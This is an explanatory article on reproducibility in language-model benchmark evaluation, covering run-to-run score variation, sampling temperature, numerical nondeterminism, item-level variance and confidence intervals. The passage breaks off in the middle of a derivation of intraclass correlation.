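# Reproducibility as a metric alongside mean accuracy in evaluating language model reasoning

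## Benchmark scores, repeated runs and the statistics of an average

In language model testing, reproducibility is how closely answers, scores and costs agree when someone reruns the same test on an unchanged system. Developers usually compare models by their average accuracy on standard tests, often from a single run. A model can answer differently on the next run, so a single-run score depends partly on chance. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Klein and Arora (2025) proposed that evaluators report reproducibility as a separate metric alongside average accuracy.

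### What a benchmark score is

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that take several steps to solve. In Game of 24, the model must use each of four given numbers once in a calculation that equals 24. In HumanEval, it writes short Python functions, which are checked with hidden tests. In HotpotQA, it answers questions that draw on several documents, and an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. When answers can't be checked mechanically, as with the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a second language model judges them.

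Each problem is an *item*, and N is the number of items. An *attempt* is one answer by the system to one item, which the scorer marks 1 for right or 0 for wrong. A *run* is one attempt at every item in the benchmark, and its score is the share of items the system got right.

That score depends on the whole *configuration*, which is everything the tester holds fixed between runs: the model, prompt, settings, tools, scoring and any procedure wrapped around the model. Scoring alone can change the result a great deal. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one model's answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and applied three different rules for picking the final number out of the text. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. Rerunning a configuration will not reveal a faulty scoring rule, because every run uses the same one.

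A *reasoning strategy* is the procedure wrapped around the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Self-consistency samples several such chains and takes a vote on the final answer. Tree of Thoughts has the model generate alternative partial solutions, evaluates them and searches the resulting tree. ReAct-style tool-using agents alternate written reasoning with actions, such as looking up a document, and feed each result into the next step. *Reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, do not need such a procedure because their developers trained them to work through a problem at length on their own.

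### Why the answers differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random in proportion to them. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how even the odds are. If token i has logit yᵢ, its probability is

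P(i) = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 1. At T = 1 the likelier one has a probability of 73%; at T = 0.5 it has 88%, and at T = 2 only 62%. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely draw early in a solution can send the rest down another route.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software normally picks the token with the highest logit instead, which is called *greedy decoding*. This removes the random draw and should give the same text every time, but it does not always do so. Using greedy decoding, Verma ran one prompt through a model alone and then in batches with other requests, and in one batch the text differed from the original starting at the 58th token. The likely cause is that a chip processing a different batch may add numbers in a different order, which slightly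 changes the rounding and can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. Verma did not record the logits at the point where the texts diverged, so this explanation is an inference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that whole scores can also change for agents at temperature 0.

Many reasoning models do not let the tester choose greedy decoding. Microsoft lists temperature as an unsupported setting for the reasoning models on its Azure service. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) catalogues 205 models, of which 33 offered no control over temperature, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 on. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, according to company documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Because testers cannot turn off the randomness in these systems, they have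 to measure it.

### Five items, four runs

Suppose a tester runs one configuration on a benchmark of five items (N = 5) and repeats this for a total of four runs (R = 4). The results are invented, and a 1 marks a correct attempt.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
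| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Run score | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 50% (mean) |

The *item success rate*, p, is the probability that this configuration solves a given item in one attempt. The last column estimates p from only four attempts, so the estimate is rough. Item A was solved in all four, but an item with a true rate of 0.8 would also be solved in all four about 41% of the time.

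*Mean accuracy* is the average of the item success rates over the benchmark. Here the estimate is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/5 = 0.5, which is also the average of the four run scores. A tester who stopped after one run would have reported 40% or, less likely, 80%.

The four runs differ from their mean by −10, +30, −10 and −10 percentage points, and the squares of these differences sum to 1,200. Dividing by R − 1 = 3 gives the *variance*, 400. We divide by 3 rather than 4 because the runs lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one. The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, 20 points, which is how far a single run typically lands from the mean. This spread of whole-benchmark scores is the *run-to-run variation*.

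The *standard error* measures the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of R, here 20/√4 = 10 points. More runs shrink the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many. They also improve the estimate of the standard deviation but don't reduce it, because the system's results still vary as much from run to run.

A *95% confidence interval* is usually calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the formula Miller (2024) recommends for benchmark scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For the table, this gives 30% to 70%. The "95%" means that if many testers each repeated the four runs and computed an interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true mean accuracy. The multiplier 1.96 assumes a large sample. For four runs, Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 3.18, which widens the interval to 18%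 to 82%. Even this interval is approximate, because the scores can take only a few values. It also treats the five items as fixed, whereas Miller treats items as a sample from a wider pool and computes the standard error from the spread between them.

### Where the randomness sits

The items in the table do not contribute equally to the scatter. A and E came out the same way in every run, and all the movement came from B, C and D. A short calculation gives the general rule. An attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. Its squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² when it succeeds and p² when it fails. Weighting each by its probability gives the variance of a single attempt:

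p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so items that the system never solves or always solves add no noise.

If the attempts in a run are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the run score is the sum of p(1 − p) over all items divided by N². If the last column of the table gives the true rates, the sum is 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.625, and dividing by 25 gives a variance of 0.025, or a standard deviation of about 16 points. The four runs had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is not an unusual difference from 16 for so few runs. On a benchmark of 1,000 items with the same mix of success rates, the standard deviation would be only 1.1 points, even though individual answers would be just as unpredictable.

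The same rule explains how two systems can share a mean and differ in reproducibility. On a benchmark of 100 items, one configuration might always solve the same 50 and fail the rest, so it would score 50% in every run. Another might have a 50% chance of solving each item. Its mean would also be 50%, but its run scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points, and nobody could tell in advance which items it would get right.

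Consistent results can still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that is reliable but always reads two degrees too high. Item E is the benchmark equivalent, because the model fails it on every run.

Researchers disagree about whether testers should lower the temperature, on models that have that setting, to get steadier scores. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) advised setting it to 0 and fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that fewer repeats would be needed. Miller advised against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. On a true/false item that the model answers in one token, greedy decoding (temperature 0) turns a success rate of 0.7 into 1 and a rate of 0.4 into 0. In Miller's example, the success rates are spread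 evenly from one third to 1, and the change raises mean accuracy from 67% to 75%, so the tester gets a steadier measurement, but of a different configuration. Miller's advice is better for testing how a system behaves in use, because the tester then needs to measure the variation at the settings people will use.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

In its strictest sense, reproducibility means producing the same tokens in the same order every time. Verma calls this bitwise replay. Engineers need it to trace a bug or audit a decision, but most benchmark users don't. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured agreement in the raw text separately from agreement in the extracted answer, because two differently worded outputs can both give option (a). When Verma switched on prefix caching, a speed-up that reuses earlier computation, the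 text changed on 34 to 47% of mathematics items across three models, while mean accuracy moved by less than one point.

From here on, reproducibility means similar results from repeated runs of an unchanged configuration. Verma calls this statistical reproducibility and asks that the metrics agree within an interval declared beforehand. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, similarly count a repetition as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual outputs differ.

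A result may also hold up when the prompt, the model version or the laboratory changes. This is most clearly called robustness, and reproducibility does not guarantee it. Potamitis and colleagues point out that a system can handle a reworded question well but be inconsistent when given the identical question twice, or the other way round.

Fields define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" when the data, code and model are all the same, and "reproducibility" when the same model is used on new data. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, uses "reproducibility" when a different team gets the result with the original team's materials, and "replicability" when that team builds its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025)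 found that studies of commercial models fit neither definition well, partly because the models change. Repeated runs have the same problem, because a tester who reaches a model over the internet can hold the prompt and settings fixed but must rely on the provider to say whether the rest of the configuration changed.

### The proposal

Researchers were concerned about variation in benchmark scores before *ReasonBENCH*. In 2024 Madaan, Singh and colleagues, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, compared the scores of ten models trained with different random starting weights but otherwise identical. Their comparison measured variation between trained models rather than between repeated runs of one finished model. In the same year Atil and colleagues reran finished models at temperature 0, Blackwell and colleagues studied how repeated runs reduce the uncertainty of a score, and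 Miller set out the standard errors.

Potamitis and colleagues frame their argument in the older terms of bias and variance, using "bias" for systematic error, which accuracy captures, and "variance" for the instability of results between runs. They argue that evaluators of reasoning have attended almost entirely to bias, by reporting average accuracy from one run or a handful, and have neglected variance. They add that in medicine, law or finance, whether anyone can trust a system may depend on the lower end of its range of results. They conclude that reproducibility should be "a first-class metric alongside average performance".

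They fix the configuration and vary only the execution. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used ten runs for each combination of model, strategy and task; a later revision used 30. Both versions record each run's cost in dollars as well as how well it did, and the revision treats cost, like accuracy, as a random quantity. The revision also explains that the researchers did not fix random seeds because they wanted to measure the variation that a user of these models would see, and because most of the providers offer no seed setting.

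## How much scores change between identical runs, and why

In the revised *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis and colleagues compared ten reasoning strategies on the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. They also compared twelve models by giving them the same prompts and having each answer directly, without a strategy. The six benchmarks were small: 100 Game of 24 puzzles, 100 HumanEval functions, 100 HotpotQA questions, 109 university-level science problems from SciBench, 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 50 requests for a Shakespearean sonnet containing three given words. Some models had fewer than the planned 30 runs per combination.

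Average scores over the six benchmarks ranged from 23% (DeepSeek R1) to 76% (Gemini 3 Flash) for the models, and from 9% to 45% for the strategies. One run is enough to tell the top of such a list from the bottom, but not always to rank close competitors. On HotpotQA, Potamitis and colleagues compared single runs of the two leading strategies, ReAct and Fleet of Agents (which develops several chains of reasoning at once and keeps the promising ones). The better strategy won only 77% of the time. In the same comparison for models, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of cases.

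These win rates depend heavily on benchmark size. Suppose two systems each have a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points on 100 items. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, so with a true gap of 3.1 points, the better system wins 77% of the time. On 1,000 similar items, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 1.3 points, and with the same gap the better system would win 99% of the time. The 77% is therefore specific to a test of 100 HotpotQA questions, and a longer test would rank the same two strategies more reliably.

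### Coding agents

Scores still vary somewhat between runs on a larger benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus used the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. In each item, an agent tries to fix a reported fault in a real software project, and automated tests check the fix. They paired each of three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with each of two scaffolds, the programs that let a model run commands and edit files. They tested each pair at temperature 0 and at the developer's suggested temperature, and ran each of these twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

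Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, and its runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Across all twelve configurations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The researchers point out that many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs, and rerunning one configuration can change its score by that much.

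Fewer repeated runs are available for the much stronger models released since then, but they show the same kind of variation. *GateTruth* (2026) ran three Claude models three times each on a chip design benchmark and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.5 points. In the single runs reported on its leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by 4.9 points, but over three runs the lead was only 1.2 points. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) ran three coding agents five times each and found standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points.

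Other recent systems' scores varied little between runs. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), an agent built on MiniMax M2.5 attempted all of SWE-bench Verified five times and scored between 79.6% and 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the same 500 problems four times in each of several settings that involved machine-checked proofs, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.3 points. *ORAgentBench* (2026) describes the spread of its three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as modest, but one of the three was chosen because it was closest to the main published result, which would tend to make the spread look smaller.

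A model can get a similar score in two runs while giving different answers. *CatchBench* (2026), which tests when a failure can be caught, asked models to name one step in each of 126 records of agents at work. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 both scored 45.2% but named different steps in 9 of the records. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 47.6% and 50.0% and named different steps in 6. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times each on 28 particle-physics tasks. The mean score had an average standard deviation of only 1.3 points, but 17.5% of the model–task pairs passed in some runs and failed in others.

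A large share of items can have mixed results, succeeding in some identical runs and failing in others. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and other recent models three times on each coding task. Results were mixed for 22.8% of the task–configuration pairs, more than the 16.2% that succeeded all three times. In *XRepoSkill* (2026), an agent using a DeepSeek model averaged 45.6% over four runs on a benchmark of long coding tasks. It solved 77.9% of the issues at least once but only 17.7% every time.

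### What chance alone predicts

Chance variation on individual items is enough to explain most of these spreads. The *within-item variance*, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. Under the earlier formula for independent attempts, the standard deviation of a run's score is √(W/N).

W has an upper limit that depends only on mean accuracy. If every item had the same success rate, W would equal m(1 − m), where m is the mean accuracy. When some items are easier than others, part of that total is *between-item variance*, B, the variance of the success rates themselves:

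m(1 − m) = B + W

In the five-item example from the previous section, m is 0.5 and the total of 0.25 splits into B = 0.125 and W = 0.125. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split, using the terms "data noise" and "prediction noise".

For DeepSWE-preview's 31.4% on 500 items, the upper limit is √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.1 points. The observed value of 1.0 points is lower, as expected if the agent nearly always solves some items and nearly always fails others.

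Scores can vary much more between runs on smaller benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested small open reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks that included MATH500, which has 500 problems, and AIME 2024, a US school competition with 30. One extra correct answer on AIME 2024 adds 3.3 percentage points. *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran three newer models three times each on 72 game-programming tasks. The table compares some of the observed standard deviations with the upper limit for independent attempts, both in percentage points.

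| System and benchmark | Items | Runs | Mean | Observed | Upper limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 10 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 8.3 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH500 | 500 | 3 | 84.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B, MATH500 | 500 | 3 | 12.0% | 6.5 | 1.5 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.8-Max, GameLogicBench | 72 | 3 | 45.4% | 4.2 | 5.9 | *GameLogicBench* |
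| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 | *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* |
| Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 10 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 | *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* |
| MiniMax M2.5 agent, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5 | 80.0% | 0.4 | 1.8 | *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with proofs, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4 | 84.4% | 0.9 | 1.6 | *SWE-Proof* |

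Being under the limit is a weak test, but the share of items with mixed results gives a sharper one. An item with success rate p succeeds in all three runs with probability p³ and fails in all three with probability (1 − p)³, so its results are mixed with probability 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p). Dividing the share of mixed items in three runs by 3 therefore estimates W.

In the following cases, scores vary about as much as they would if each task had its own fixed success rate and every attempt were a separate draw. In *GameLogicBench*, 34.7% of tasks had mixed results for Qwen-3.8-Max, which gives W = 0.116 and a predicted standard deviation of 4.0 points. The observed value was 4.2. For GLM-5.2, the predicted value was 3.5 and the observed value 3.7. For Kimi K3, the predicted value was 4.1 and the observed value 3.7. A similar calculation works for five attempts. DeepSWE-preview with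 the second scaffold solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% every time, which implies a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues observed 1.5. For Devstral-2, the implied range was 1.0 to 1.2 and the observed value 1.1.

Scores vary between runs much more on some questions than on others. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave GPT-4o each of 41 data-science questions 100 times. On easy data-preparation questions, the scores did not vary at all. On hard predictive-modelling questions, their measure of instability reached its maximum, with about as many fully correct answers as failures. A benchmark made up mostly of the easy questions would give nearly the same score every time.

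A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain. The MiniMax agent's was 0.37 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true value extends to about 1.1 points. The agent may be unusually consistent, or its five scores may be close together by chance.

The calculation can also reveal variation that item-level chance is unlikely to explain. The SimpleRL-Zoo model in the table averaged 12.0% on MATH500 with a standard deviation more than four times the limit. Scores from independent attempts are very unlikely to vary that much, even with only three runs, so something probably changed that affected many items at once. The calculation also casts doubt on a figure in the text of *A Sober Look*, which gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs. With 30 items, scores from independent attempts cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest value for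 a 30- or 40-item benchmark in the paper's main results table is 9.0. The 15 is more likely the difference between the best and worst runs.

### Sampling and rounding

Lowering the temperature, which makes the draw of each token less random, did little to make scores more consistent between runs in a test by Potamitis and colleagues. They ran three strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, on three benchmarks. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and benchmark always scored 0 or always 100%, so they could not show any effect. In the other seven, scores varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. The mean hardly changed.

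Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar result. In four of their six pairs of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was higher at temperature 0, and in the other two it was the same. The largest relative increase, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, could still arise by chance in ten runs, so their data do not establish that greedy decoding makes agents less consistent. But it did lower DeepSWE-preview's mean accuracy with the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

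Some of the variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from rounding, which depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can change with the batch or the number of chips, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

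Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding and a common 16-bit number format. Changing the batch size and the number and type of processors shifted accuracy by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. Their remedy stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does all calculations in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors much smaller. Testers can do this only with models they run themselves.

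Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging several runs. Some of that is probably run-to-run variation. If each average came from ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance.

The temperature test by Potamitis and colleagues shows that removing token sampling is not enough to remove the variation. It does not support their broader conclusion that sampling is not the main explanation for instability. Sampling may still cause most of the divergence at ordinary temperatures, while at temperature 0 a rarer event, such as a reversed tie, is enough to make runs diverge. Some strategies also make random choices of their own. Fleet of Agents, for example, draws at random when it decides which chains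 of reasoning to continue, even at temperature 0.

### How a small difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference was at the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. In both cases the texts diverged within the first 1% of an attempt.

One of their examples is a request to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists split into pages. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, added the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right location and succeeded.

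Early divergence between attempts may explain why temperature 0 does so little to reduce variation in agents' scores. Once two attempts diverge near the start, nearly all of the task remains, and their later decisions can differ as much as they would at a higher temperature. The variance of an attempt's result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so it depends on how often attempts succeed, not on how much randomness made them diverge.

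Bjarnason and colleagues expect the variation to increase as agents take on longer tasks, but they did not test this directly by comparing short tasks with long ones. They measured the position of the first token that differs between two attempts, but many attempts that diverge early still reach the same result. The newer agents also score steadily on SWE-bench Verified, where every attempt takes many steps, so a long chain of steps need not produce a large spread when the agent is good at the task.

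### Evaluators and judges

Strategies that use a model to guide the search add another source of noise. In Tree of Thoughts, an evaluator, usually the same model, estimates which partial solutions are worth continuing. If the evaluator gives a low score to the only partial solution that leads to 24, the search drops it and cannot recover.

Game of 24 allows a clean test of the evaluator's effect, because a program can check whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. Potamitis and colleagues replaced the usual evaluator with such a program and left three search strategies otherwise unchanged. The mean score rose and the spread of run scores fell for all three. Of the four interventions they tried, only this one reduced the spread. Part of the reduction may be a side effect of the higher mean, since puzzles the system solves nearly every time contribute almost no variance. A perfect evaluator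 also requires a task in which a computer can check partial solutions, so the result mostly shows how much a better evaluator could help.

The other two interventions did not reduce the spread. Raising the reasoning effort of three models, which lets them write more before they answer, did not reliably change the mean or the spread. Clearer prompts and better parsers, the programs that extract the final answer, raised the mean for all ten strategies. For direct prompting, it rose from 10.6% to 31.3%. Potamitis and colleagues report that the confidence intervals stayed about as wide as before, but in their published figures the interval is wider for eight of the ten strategies. This is expected when success rates rise from near zero towards one half, because the variance, p(1 − p), rises too.

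In each of three pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family, the larger model had a higher mean score and a smaller spread. Using a more capable model may therefore improve consistency more than any change in settings.

When a model judges the final answers, its own inconsistency affects the score. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models pairs of answers to 29 questions and asked 50 times which answer in each pair was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. About a third of the questions had no such reversals, while one had 56%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied at random. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever answer came first, so some of the reversals would not occur if the order stayed fixed.

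Temperature 0 helped these judges much more than it helped agents. Reversals fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. This is likely because a verdict is much shorter than an agent's attempt, so a small difference between runs has less text in which to grow.

In *ReasonBENCH*, the judge, o3-mini, affects scores only on Humanity's Last Exam. Potamitis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation they attribute to the reasoning systems may come from the judge. Comparing an answer with a known correct one is usually easier than choosing between two good essays, so 13.6% is probably too high an estimate for this kind of judging. A tester can measure how much variation the judge adds by having it score the same saved answers several times.

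### Tools, time limits and shared mistakes

An agent's results also depend on things outside the model, such as how long a program takes to run. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, the time an agent needed for the same task had a standard deviation of 2.2 to 4.8 minutes, depending on the configuration. If there is a time limit, an attempt can fail just because it is slow.

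Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to complete one of four scientific tasks, such as predicting the folded structure of 300 RNA sequences with a specialist program. They varied the instructions, the time limit, the model and two other features, which made 432 configurations for each task, and ran each one five times. Of these configurations, 42% finished in some runs but not in others. They then analysed only the runs that had finished and made a genuine attempt, on the three tasks where the specialist program outperforms the model alone. Differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 53.9%.

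These scores vary far more than those on SWE-bench Verified, even though the RNA task alone has 300 sequences. This is because the agent writes one program and applies it to all the sequences, so a mistake in that program can spoil every prediction. Dividing W by 300 would badly underestimate the variation, because the number of independent attempts in a run is closer to one.

The amount of variation also differed greatly between tasks. When agents classified stretches of human DNA, nearly every finished run beat a trivial baseline, and repeated runs gave consistent results on this measure. More than half of the finished runs failed to beat the baseline when agents estimated the distance of galaxies from images, and repeated runs of the same configuration often gave different results.

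### Where the unexplained quarter comes from

Potamitis and colleagues also divided the variance of all their item-level results among possible causes. They took the causes in a fixed order and attributed to each as much of the remaining variance as it could explain: the benchmark and the system, the combination of the two, item difficulty, the combination of system and item, the run, and finally the number of tokens used. The residual is the variance left unexplained.

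The run accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. The residual was much larger, at 24.8% and 26.7%, and the paper describes it as variance that no observable feature of the design can explain.

The figure for the run includes only luck that affects a whole run, such as a day on which the system did better on most items. If the system solves item B and misses item C in one run, and does the reverse in the next, the two run scores are equal and the change is counted in the residual. So repeating a test probably matters despite the small figure for the run, and the large residual probably isn't a sign that something unknown is disturbing the results.

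In the five-item example, differences between the items account for 50% of the variance in the 20 results, differences between the four run scores account for 12%, and the remaining 38% is residual. The run and residual shares both arise only because some items came out differently on different attempts. With more items, good and bad luck cancel out more completely within each run, so the run's share shrinks. If all attempts in *ReasonBENCH* were independent, the run would account for roughly 0.3% of the variance. The actual figures are somewhat higher, which may mean that small changes, perhaps in the providers' services, affected whole runs.

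The size of the residual is also consistent with chance. The ten strategies averaged about 29%, so the total variance of a single result is about 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.21. The run and the residual together account for 26% of that variance, so W is about 0.054. On a benchmark of 100 items, the expected standard deviation of a run's score is therefore 2.3 points. Potamitis and colleagues found standard deviations significantly above 2.1 points in 24 combinations of strategy and benchmark, and standard deviations of 4 points or more in nine.

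The residual may also contain noise from the judge and other sources, which the analysis cannot separate. The researchers leave the variance within individual problems to future work. But a quarter of the variance in single results is what one would expect from systems that solve many items only some of the time. Averaging over 100 items removes most of this variance from the score.

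## What a confidence interval around a reasoning score covers

Suppose a tester runs one configuration five times on a benchmark of 100 items and finds a mean accuracy of 60%. The 95% confidence interval around that score could be ±2.1 points or ±8.6 points, depending on what the tester wants to know.

On the *fixed-benchmark reading*, the score describes the configuration's accuracy on exactly these 100 items, and the narrower interval applies. On the *population reading*, the score estimates accuracy on a wider set of possible items, from which these 100 are a sample, and the wider interval applies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2026) calls the two quantities *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*.

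### Deriving the two variances

If the items are fixed and the attempts are independent, the score of one run has a variance of W/N, where W is the within-item variance. Averaging R runs divides this by R, which gives

Var(score) = W/(NR) on the fixed-benchmark reading.

On the population reading, chance also determines which items are in the benchmark. Each item's success rate is then a random draw too, and the variance of these rates is the between-item variance B. An item's average result varies by B because of the choice of item, and by a further W/R because of the randomness of the attempts. For N independently drawn items,

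Var(score) = (B + W/R)/N on the population reading.

In the example, let B = 0.18 and W = 0.06, which add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. On the fixed-benchmark reading, the variance is 0.06/500 = 0.00012. Its square root, the standard error, is 1.1 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of 57.9% to 62.1%. On the population reading, the variance is (0.18 + 0.012)/100 = 0.00192, and further runs would reduce only the 0.012 term. The standard error is 4.4 points, and the interval is 51.4% to 68.6%.

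Two tasks with the same mean can have different values of B and W. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work by Keller and colleagues, gives an example from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied less across repeats of the same question but more from one question to another.

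A tester can estimate W by calculating p(1 − p) for each item from the observed share of successes, averaging over the items, and multiplying by R/(R − 1) to correct for the small number of attempts. The estimate of B is then the variance of the observed shares minus W/R. A single run can't separate W from B, because every observed share is 0 or 1 and p(1 − p) is always zero. The population interval can be calculated without separating them. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the item averages divided by √N, so Miller can calculate the interval from a single run. In the example, one run would give an interval of about ±9.6 points.

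The spread of the run scores also gives a fixed-benchmark interval, as in the earlier example with four runs. But five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78 and the interval typically widens from 2.1 to about 3.0 points on each side. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also recommends using the item-level results, because estimates from run scores alone can be quite inaccurate. However, the item-level formula assumes independent attempts, so it misses anything that shifts a whole run, such as a change in the provider's service, which will show up in the run scores.

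### Choosing a reading

*Measuring all the noises* argues that the fixed-benchmark reading is appropriate only when those particular questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of open mathematical problems. Suppose two models answer 100 true/false questions deterministically, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is better by exactly 2 points on these questions, and rerunning the test would not change that. But the number of correct answers would vary by about 5 between sets of 100 such questions, so the result is very weak evidence that the second model is better in general.

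The fixed-benchmark reading is useful in more cases than this argument implies. A laboratory that reruns a published benchmark to check another laboratory's score needs to know how far two scores on the same items may differ by chance. So does a developer who reruns one set of tests after every software update.

The population reading has its own weakness, because benchmark authors rarely draw their items at random from any wider set. Miller describes the wider set as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. A population interval covers the chance variation from getting one set of items instead of another equally good set. It does not cover the possibility that a model saw the items in training, or that the benchmark differs from the work people will give the model.

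### Pooling all the attempts

Treating the 500 attempts in the example as independent results would give a variance of 0.24/500 = 0.00048 and an interval extending 4.3 points to each side. That interval is half as wide as it should be for the population reading and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed-benchmark reading.

Pooling makes the interval too narrow on the population reading because attempts at the same item tend to have the same result. Five attempts at one item give less information about items in general than one attempt at each of five items. On the fixed-benchmark reading, pooling makes the interval too wide because it counts differences in difficulty between items as noise, although each item's difficulty stays the same from run to run.

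The size of both errors depends on the *intraclass correlation*,

ρ = B/(B + W)

which is the correlation between two attempts at the same item. It is 0 if every item has the same success rate, and 1 if the system always solves some items and never solves the rest. Dividing the population variance by the pooled variance, (B + W)/(NR), gives

(RB + W)/(B + W) = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

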